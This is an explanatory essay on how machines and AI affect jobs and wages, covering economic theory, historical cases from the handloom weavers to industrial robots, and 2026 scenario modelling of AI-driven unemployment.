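It seems to follow that business would have less reason to oppose full employment on Kalecki's third ground, but also less reason to care whether people were employed at all. Marx's reserve army is useful to employers because they will want to hire its members in the next boom. If firms could expand by renting more computing power, they would not need people in reserve, and the unemployed would hold down wages without ever being in demand. This is an inference, and so far AI has come nowhere near replacing workers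 in general.

Machines might also make it easier to monitor the people who still have jobs. In the Shapiro-Stiglitz model, better monitoring lowers the wage that firms need to pay. If employers in the example caught slackers after five weeks instead of a year, the wage needed at 1 percent unemployment would fall from $110 to about $20. In the limiting case, described in lecture slides from Reed College, employers observe effort perfectly and this kind of unemployment disappears. So AI monitoring could in principle raise employment while lowering pay.

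In most markets, a lower price helps to restore sales when demand falls. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that when demand for labour falls, wages can't drop far enough to restore employment, because below a certain wage people would stop making an effort. If AI reduced the number of workers firms wanted at each wage, pay would fall and unemployment would rise in their model.

The threat of being replaced by a machine may lower workers' wages even if they keep their jobs. Suppose a machine could do an hour of someone's work for $40 and that person's next-best job pays $15 an hour. Any wage between $15 and $40 is better for both sides than parting, and if they split the difference, the wage is $27.50. If the machine's cost drops to $20, the same split gives $17.50. Nobody knows how much this threat has lowered actual wages, so this too is an inference, based on ordinary bargaining theory.

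### Is it bargaining power or technology?

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, think the emphasis on machines is mistaken. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they blame weak American wage growth since 1979 on political choices. They say governments failed to protect the right to organise unions, let the minimum wage lose value, and tolerated high unemployment for long periods. McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, cites the institute's estimate that productivity rose more than 90 percent between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose 33 percent.

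Bivens and Zipperer think employers have more power over wages than they would in a competitive market, because changing jobs is hard. People have to search, rearrange childcare, switch health insurance and leave their colleagues, so an employer can pay somewhat less than a worker is worth without losing the worker. A range of wages is therefore possible for the same job, and unions, minimum wages and the state of the labour market help to decide where in the range the wage ends up. In a competitive market, supply and demand fix a single wage, so economists who assume this kind of market naturally explain a wage change by looking for something like a new technology that has shifted demand.

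They also argue from history that technology is not the problem, because workers have not done worst when it advanced fastest. American productivity grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than it has since 2007, and unemployment was lower. In the late 1990s the internet spread, productivity growth picked up, and most workers got good raises, which Bivens and Zipperer attribute to very low unemployment. Even under the most optimistic forecasts they cite, in which AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, that growth would only return to its post-war pace.

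This is good evidence that wages can rise during fast technical progress. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that helps workers and one that replaces them might raise output per hour equally but have opposite effects on the demand for labour. David Ricardo changed his mind in the early nineteenth century and accepted that machinery could harm workers.

Bargaining power also has limits. In the example with the machine that costs $20 an hour, even the strongest union could win at most $20, where it could once have won $40. Institutions affect where the wage falls within the range, but technology helps set the top. A union can push beyond that by bargaining over whether the employer may use the machine at all, and some American union contracts do restrict new technology. Such restrictions protect existing jobs, though non-union and foreign competitors can still use the machine.

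Moraitis takes a more radical view. He thinks capitalist growth inherently weakens demand for labour, because productivity gains both put people out of work and slow the expansion that would rehire them. If he is right, stronger unions and more public spending would ease the problem without removing its cause. But productivity grew fast and demand for labour was strong in both the post-war decades and the late 1990s, which counts against his view at least as much as it supports the institute's.

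Bivens and Zipperer admit that AI could be the exception. In a 2026 webinar, the Economic Policy Institute said its level of alarm about AI was low, and recommended the same measures as before: stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. But its economists said that if AI did cause unprecedented job losses and make labour less valuable, the technology's owners would gain and everyone else would lose, so ownership would have to be redistributed.

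## What happened to jobs and wages when earlier machines replaced workers?

The English economist David Ricardo argued for years that machinery did not harm workers. If a new machine let stocking makers produce the same output with fewer people, he thought, the money that had paid the others would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire them to make something else. In Parliament in 1819, he denied that machines made employers want fewer workers. In 1821 he withdrew this opinion and accepted that machinery could harm workers, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

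In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 that he spends each year on wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself, which leaves £5,500 for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people as before. He is no poorer, and as long as the machine keeps his profit at £2,000, he has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

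Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery. He wrote that owners usually introduced it gradually and out of new savings, and that cheaper goods would let them save more and hire more people later. He also thought that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In a private letter of the same year, he considered what would happen if machines needed no workers, and concluded that there would be no demand for labour.

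John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which he wrote early in the Depression. He meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, which he called "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. Incomes have since risen within his range, but hours have fallen much less than he expected. In the countries that Huberman and Minns studied, workers averaged about 31 hours a week in 2000.

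Ricardo and Keynes both expected new work to appear eventually, but they were less definite about how long it would take or what would happen to people in the meantime.

### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first made weavers better off. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Hand spinners lost their trade, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806, but less than them in 1820.

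| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 121 | 124 |

Consumer prices were slightly higher by the 1820s, so the weavers' real pay had more than halved. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. By 1830 the weekly wage had fallen to 75 pence.

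The power loom, which wove cloth in factories, can't fully explain the first part of the fall in weavers' pay, though it is the usual explanation. Britain had only about 14,150 power looms in 1820. By then a power loom worked roughly as fast as a good hand weaver, according to the loom speeds in Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016). Factories ran power looms for 12 to 14 hours a day, so all of them together could do the work of somewhat more than 20,000 weavers, about a tenth of the trade. Meanwhile 56,000 more people had taken up hand weaving, and the army had discharged large numbers of men after Waterloo. Ricardo wrote that the end of a war pushes wages down in this way. The power loom better explains why weavers' pay never recovered, since Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

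Acemoglu and Johnson think most of the weavers who stayed had nowhere better to go, because cotton factories were not expanding fast enough to take them and no other industry near them was booming. Some stayed because they hated factory discipline. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families. There were still between 200,000 and 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, so anyone looking only at employment would have seen little wrong.

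The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a research brief from MIT, attributes Ricardo's change of mind about machinery to what he saw of the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson call this likely, since he sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws from 1819, but they acknowledge that nobody has found exactly when he changed his view. Ricardo's chapter on machinery argues from hypothetical numbers and does not mention the weavers.

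### Did British workers in general gain?

Allen (2009) argued in *Engels' pause* that workers other than the weavers were slow to gain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. Allen named the early period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s.

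In Allen's account, the new technology raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate climbed from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Owners saved part of their profits and built more mills and machines. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they had enough capital for wages to start rising along with output. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half, and returned to its old level around 1900.

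Economic historians have argued for decades about real wages during the Industrial Revolution. A real wage is money pay divided by the cost of living, and the sources for both are poor. Nicholas Crafts (2020) collects the rival estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

| Estimate for Britain, 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
| Output per worker (Crafts's correction) | 39% |
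| Real wages (Charles Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's prices) | 18% |
| Real wages (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Gregory Clark) | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, wages kept up with output and there was no pause. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a new price index from the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and it came out much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. But even by Clark's figure, wages grew only about 0.6 percent a year, so nobody in this dispute thinks British workers became much better off within a decade or two.

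Crafts accepts the low wage figures but disputes what Allen concludes about labour's share. Suppose a worker who used to make 100 yards of cloth and earn the value of 60 now makes 200 and earns the value of 120. Labour's share is still 60 percent, but if the price of cloth has halved relative to bread, the worker can buy no more bread than before. Something like this happened in Britain, which exported cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts measures wages against the price of what Britain produced and finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to about 60 percent in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners. He concludes that economists should look elsewhere for a historical case of machines cutting labour's share.

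Other causes may have slowed wage growth more than machines did. Wars and bad harvests made food expensive, and the population was growing by more than 1 percent a year. Crafts estimates that population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Acemoglu and Johnson stress politics. Fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Workers' rights, the railways and the stock of capital all grew in the same few decades, so we can't tell from the wage series which of them ended the pause. In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor doubts that such patchy data from a country without a welfare state can predict much about AI.

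### Leaving the farm

The largest movement of workers out of any one kind of job was out of farming. In 1801 about 36 percent of British workers were in agriculture. In the United States the share was about 41 percent in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and under 2 percent in 2000. Tractors, better seeds and fertiliser let far fewer people grow much more food.

Ricardo quoted Adam Smith's remark that the desire for food is limited by "the narrow capacity of the human stomach", but the desire for other goods has no clear limit. Total employment kept growing as farming became more productive. People ate somewhat better but spent most of the gain on other things, so the new jobs were in factories, shops, offices and hospitals.

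The change took most of a century, and much of it happened as farm children took other jobs, which is easier than changing trades at 50. The change went badly when other jobs were scarce. In the worst years of the Depression, some Americans moved back to the land because they couldn't find work in the cities. After the Second World War, the mechanical cotton picker put many sharecroppers in the South out of work, a large number of them black, and those who went north often arrived in cities that were starting to lose factory jobs.

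### The telephone operators

Most of these changes happened too slowly, and alongside too many others, for anyone to isolate the effect of a single machine. The automation of telephone calls is an exception. In 1920 an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women, and AT&T, the main telephone company, was the largest employer in the country. Over the next 20 years telephone companies installed mechanical switches in over half of the American network, so callers could dial for themselves.

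Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities switched to dial telephones at different times. They found the dates in company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Most of their analysis covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940, usually all at once. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators from one census to the next, because most of the women changed their surnames when they married.

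Ten years later, operators in cities that switched were less likely to be working than either operators elsewhere or similar women in other jobs, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left work. Many women of the time stopped working as they got older anyway, which limits the size of the measured effect, but this was one of the few jobs that offered women a career.

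Younger women fared differently. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The job had made up about 2 percent of employment in that age group, but the share of young women with a job did not fall, because more of them became typists and secretaries or took lower-paid work serving food. The study found no sign that wages fell, though its wage data are limited.

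Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women because so many were available. But the new jobs did not fully make up for the lost ones in cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Depression had reduced spending, so recovery depended partly on aggregate demand.

This is among the best evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of an occupation. But the occupation was a small part of total employment, and clerical work was growing nationwide at the time.

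### The warning of 1964

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee argued that computers combined with automatic machines, which it called cybernation, would soon produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. It warned that the economy would lose its means of distributing what it produced, because most people got their income from a job. It proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

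Unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 1964. By 1969 it was 3.5 percent, and the number of Americans with a job had risen from about 69 million to about 78 million. The share of adults with a job was about 56 percent in 1964 and is 59.3 percent now.

The committee greatly overestimated what the computers of the 1960s could do. It also mistook unemployment caused largely by weak spending for the start of a permanent decline in work. Congress had cut taxes a few weeks before the memorandum appeared, spending on the Vietnam War followed, and employers hired the people the committee had expected machines to replace.

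### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, studied what happened to employment as robots replaced factory workers in the United States. It compared commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work. Some zones had many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, and others had few. Employment did worse in the more exposed zones once the robots arrived. Before 1990 these zones had been on a similar path to the others, and the effect was separate from that of imports from China and Mexico.

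In the published version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, summarised by MIT Sloan, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. There are about 1.6 adults for every worker, so this is a loss of just over three jobs per robot. The total loss was about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3 percent of American employment. The local effects were larger because people in other areas gained from cheaper goods without losing jobs. The national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

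Studies of other countries over similar years found different results. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used much the same method in Germany and found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Most workers already in the affected plants kept a job there, often doing something different. The loss fell on young people because manufacturers hired fewer of them. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found higher productivity and no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that robots raised employment.

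One likely reason for the difference is that Germany and Japan export many of the goods that robots help make, so lower costs brought in more foreign orders. This gain comes partly at the expense of workers elsewhere. Michael Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern among Spanish firms, where those that installed robots added jobs while competitors without robots cut them. Studies that look only at firms with robots will therefore tend to find that automation creates jobs.

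### Where the new jobs came from

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that 63 percent of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in the 1940s, as reported in VoxEU's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024). They used the US Census Bureau's list of job titles, which the Bureau uses to classify what people write on their census forms and updates every decade or so. They compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 to find new titles, such as wind turbine technician, and linked these to census records of who worked in which occupation.

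The figure is rough, because the census counts people by occupation, not by job title, and some new titles only describe old work in more detail. Still, it helps explain why the 1964 committee went wrong. Its members could see which jobs machines might take, but they could not list jobs that nobody had yet thought of.

The kind of new work has also changed. According to an earlier draft by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), most new work in the first four decades after the war was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also used patents to distinguish inventions that replace workers from inventions that help them. Over the past 40 years, the inventions that replace workers have reduced demand for labour by a growing amount, while the boost to demand from those that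 help workers has not grown.

### How far the past is a guide

Machines have replaced workers for about 250 years without causing a lasting fall in the share of people who have jobs. People work far fewer hours than in 1870, mostly because higher wages let them. But particular groups lost heavily, often for the rest of their working lives, and British wages took two generations or more to start rising steadily. Mass unemployment came more from slumps in spending than from machines.

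When earlier machines replaced workers, new jobs appeared because each machine did only a few tasks and left others that only people could do. Spinning machines could not weave, and tractors could not nurse the sick. A mechanical telephone switch could not type a letter, so the next generation of young women became typists. Many people conclude that AI will follow the same course, and the argument has some force, since sceptics in every period failed to name the jobs that were coming. But this history is good evidence about AI only if AI also leaves people with enough tasks that they do better or more cheaply. Economists have modelled whether new tasks appear fast enough to replace lost ones, and some compare workers with horses, which engines eventually replaced in nearly everything they did.

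The speed of automation also matters, as Keynes saw. After 20 years of automation, operators still connected calls on half of the American telephone network, and the move out of farming took three or four generations. Companies can install software faster than they can replace looms or switchboards, so workers may have less time to adjust, even if new jobs appear.

Machines can also take over the jobs that displaced workers move into. Displaced spinners went into hand weaving, which for a few decades paid better than factory work. Then the power loom took over weaving, and by 1830 a hand weaver's weekly wage was less than a third of its 1806 level. Later generations found work that the power loom could not do, on the railways and in other new industries.

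## How does automation change the demand for human work?

Economists now mostly think of all production as a long list of tasks, such as spinning and weaving. They assume that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines then affect workers both by taking tasks away from them and by making the whole economy more productive.

### The task model

Most of this work builds on Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies inventions that save labour but need more capital. Zeira found that firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity, because wages there are high enough to make the machine cheaper than workers. If a machine costs $5 an hour to run, a firm will install it where workers earn $20 an hour but not where they earn $2.

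Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the simplest form of the model. Output $Y$ comes from $n$ tasks:

$$Y = A\,X_1^{\alpha_1}X_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots X_n^{\alpha_n}$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the amounts of each task, $A$ is general efficiency, and the exponents add up to 1. With this formula, buyers always spend the same fraction of their money on each task, so if a task gets cheaper, they use proportionally more of it. Workers receive what buyers spend on the tasks that people do, and the owners of machines receive the rest. The labour share is therefore one minus the automated share of tasks, weighting each task by how much buyers spend on it.

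The average wage $w$ is total pay divided by the number of workers $L$. Since total pay is the labour share $s$ times output,

$$w = s \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds in any economy. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60 percent, and machines then take over enough tasks to cut the share to 48 percent.

| | Before | Small gain | Break-even | Large gain |
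|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $110,000 | $125,000 | $140,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $52,800 | $60,000 | $67,200 |

When firms automate, workers lose tasks, which is called displacement, and output per worker grows, which is called the productivity gain. The two effects need not be of similar size. If automation cuts labor's share of income from 60 to 48 percent, for example, average wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 25 percent, because 60 divided by 48 is 1.25.

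Suppose a firm pays workers $100 to do a task and a machine can do it for $98. If the firm switches, workers lose $100 in pay and the economy saves $2. If the machine costs only $20, workers lose the same $100 but the economy saves $80, which people can spend on other things, including things that workers make. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the first case "so-so" automation. In this model, it harms workers most because it displaces them but adds little demand for their work elsewhere.

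If owners of capital earn the same return as before, competition passes the whole saving from automation on in lower prices, and the average real wage rises. The average real wage falls only if the return on capital rises enough to absorb more than the saving. This can happen when capital is scarce, because firms that want to automate bid up the cost of machines, which also makes it more expensive to equip the people who still have jobs. Ricardo's capitalist, who paid for his machine out of money he would have spent on wages, is an extreme case of scarce capital. Allen's explanation of slow wage growth in early industrial Britain also relies on scarce capital.

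### Why labour's share has not gone to zero

Labour's share of income was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. If automation only displaced workers, that share would have shrunk towards zero as machines improved. Economists have two main explanations for why it didn't.

Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage. In their model, new tasks always raise labour's share and the demand for workers. They use data on American industries to estimate the separate effects of automation and new tasks. They attribute the slower employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

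Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, argue that unemployment caused by automation should tend towards zero. Firms keep automating only while wages are high enough to make new machines worth buying, and wages stay high only if there are plenty of tasks that need people. So if automation continues indefinitely, new tasks must be appearing faster than machines take over old ones, and the share of workers who lose their jobs each year keeps shrinking.

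This conclusion assumes that the labour share will not fall to zero. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that this is a guess about the future, which they base on the share's past stability. Anyone who thinks AI will be different can reject the assumption, and then the conclusion no longer follows.

The other explanation is that some tasks are hard to do without. Suppose design and building each make up half the cost of a house, and AI makes design almost free. People don't want much more design in each house, so nearly all the money goes to the builders. Aghion and colleagues call the human tasks "weak links" because they limit how much the economy can produce. In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none. Labour still ends up with about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential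 and expensive.

That result requires the right balance between the speed of automation and the growth of capital, which Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough to predict. The result also requires buyers to be reluctant to replace one task with another, whereas Nakamura and Zeira's result requires the opposite. Some estimates of how easily buyers switch support each assumption.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

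In the last column of the table above, the wage rises even though workers get a smaller share. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is the more likely outcome in today's rich countries.

Write the labour share as $\lambda$ and capital per hour of work as $k$. The hourly wage is

$$w = \lambda \times y(k, \lambda)$$

where $y$ is output per hour. A fall in $\lambda$ gives workers a smaller slice. It can also raise $y$, because shifting work to machines makes better use of capital that is already plentiful. If $\lambda$ were zero, workers would earn nothing. If it were 100 percent, the machines would contribute nothing. Under certain conditions a single value in between gives the highest wage, and Autor and Kausik prove that it depends only on $k$. When the actual share is above that value, automation that lowers the share raises wages.

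They estimate that the labour share is above it in all twelve countries they studied: the United States, Japan, Britain and nine other European countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the share, say from 60 to 59.4 percent, raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent if capital per hour and general efficiency stay the same. The American share fell by about 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, which they calculate accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in real wages over the period. Most of the rest came from better technology and more capital per worker. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by an amount equal to about 6 percent of the actual growth.

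The argument assumes that firms compete, that doubling workers and machines doubles output, and that the labour share changes because of innovation or investment. Autor and Kausik say that if the share fell because firms gained market power, wages would fall with it. Bivens and Zipperer think something similar happened in the United States after 1979, as employers gained bargaining power. If they are even partly right, the 16 percent is too high.

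The estimate also depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, output per hour is $k$ raised to the power $1-\lambda$. Suppose each hour of work uses $180 of capital. When labor's share falls from 60 to 59 percent, output per hour rises 5.3 percent and the wage rises 3.6 percent. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, $k$ is 0.18 and the formula gives a 3.3 percent fall in the wage instead, but the choice of units can't change the real wage. The calculation works only if general efficiency stays fixed in one particular set of units while the share changes, and the theory gives no reason to choose one set over another. A lower share can still go with higher wages, but the figures of 2.4 and 16 percent deserve little weight.

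Some workers can lose even where the average wage rises. Autor and Kausik say wages may fall in some sectors, and they expect more inequality because a few people own most of the capital. Their model also has no unemployment.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) combine the task model with unemployment in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and give no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes the AI system Claude, published the working paper in September 2026.

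One analysis divides American workers into two groups and assumes that AI directly affects only the first. That group, about 62 percent of workers, does cognitive work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second includes electricians, care workers and drivers. AI can help a person do a task or do it outright. Buyers don't easily replace one kind of task with another, so the tasks people still do are weak links that limit output.

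The scenarios all start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the tasks people do, and that people used it on a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The estimate comes from records of how people use Claude and from Census Bureau surveys of firms. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and spreads, and in how much it disrupts work.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
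|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Productivity gain on each AI task | 35% | 57% | 123% |

The 50 new tasks per 100 in the modest scenario match Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987 to 2017. In the 40 years before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation. Nobody has measured how many new tasks AI will create, so the other two values are assumptions.

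| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
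| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The simplest task model gives labour shares close to these. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of human tasks (three-quarters of 12 percent). New tasks replace a quarter of those, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks, and the labour share falls from 60 percent to just under 56. In the extreme scenario, people lose 27 percent of their tasks, which would lower the share to about 44 percent. The scenario's actual share is slightly higher, at 45 percent, mostly because buyers spend more on the human tasks that have become scarce.

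In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent while output grows by 32.4 percent. Output would have to grow by about 33 percent to keep total pay level, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital get nearly all the gain, and their income ends up 81 percent higher. The average wage still rises by 9.7 percent because it counts only people who have a job, and about the same total pay goes to fewer workers.

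Workers outside the cognitive group do well. As AI makes the economy richer, demand grows for things AI can't do, and employers have to pay more to attract people to do them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online companion to the paper, gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits could lead to more building projects and more work for builders.

The wage results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at past rates would produce, but AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. With the same technology, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than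 without AI if the supply rises by only 1 percent, and 30 percent higher if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return.

### Where the unemployment comes from

In this model, AI causes no unemployment in the long run. Displaced workers find jobs in the other group, and everyone earns the same wage, usually higher than before. Unemployment rises in the meantime because pay adjusts slowly and moving between occupations is hard.

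When demand for cognitive work falls, a lower wage could keep everyone employed. But employers seldom cut pay, so in the model the cognitive wage falls only halfway to that level each year. Firms want fewer workers at the higher wage, so they lay off the rest.

Those people then have to look elsewhere. In the United States from 2010 to 2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive group. The share was 28 percent among sales and office workers but only 10 percent among managers and professionals. In the modest scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that an hour spent searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent searching inside it. They cut this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and that many people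 would be trying to switch at once. Employers in the other group also take time to create jobs.

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of wage adjustment.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Pay adjusts at once | Half the gap each year | A tenth of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
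| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts at once, the economy has full employment despite the fastest technological change in history, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. If pay hardly moves, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs are slightly better off. The unemployment rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm automation is doing. Pay probably could not fall by 42 percent, if only because of the effort problem in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

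Korinek and colleagues also assume that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. Some people would probably stop looking, and the unemployment rate would not include them.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. Respondents forecast when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight increasingly difficult tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also forecast how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone or alongside a person, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

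The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected finding a new job to take about eight months, compared with three in normal times. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on a task that suited it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

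Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, a labour share of 57.2 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These are all close to the substantial scenario, partly because the researchers used that scenario for every input the survey had not asked about, including the number of new tasks. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The survey is useful evidence of what people expect, but the respondents had no special knowledge of how AI will develop.

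### What the scenarios leave out

The model's most important omission is robots. It assumes AI affects only cognitive work, so displaced office workers can move into physical and personal work, where wages rise by up to a third. If robots became good at building, driving and caring for people in the same years, those workers would have far fewer places to go. Korinek and colleagues stop their analysis at 2030 largely for this reason.

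The model also leaves out changes in government policy, recessions and financial crises, and its layoffs don't reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. Any of these could change the results, and a fall in spending would make unemployment higher than the tables show. But the model also ignores the extra demand from building data centres, which currently supports jobs.

Workers within each group are identical in the model, so a laid-off manager who becomes a care worker immediately earns the full wage for that work. But studies of displaced workers usually find that their pay drops by 10 to 20 percent when they take new jobs, so the model understates what individuals would lose.

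Anthropic's companion page lists objections from economists who read an early draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data show. At least two thought AI could speed up research far more than the model allows. In the model, faster research makes workers only 0.6 percent more productive by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

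Anthropic, the source of the scenarios, sells AI and has an interest in how people see it, though it is unclear which way that would bias the results, since large effects would make AI look both valuable and dangerous. The equations and inputs are public, so other economists can change an assumption and see how the results differ. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading. But the scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so low unemployment in 2026 is not evidence against any of them.

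### When automation and full employment can go together

People need to keep enough tasks that buyers want more of as the economy gets richer. Either the remaining human tasks must be hard to do without, as in the house example, or new ones must appear. New tasks would not help if AI could learn them as soon as somebody invented them, and the extreme scenario has no new tasks.

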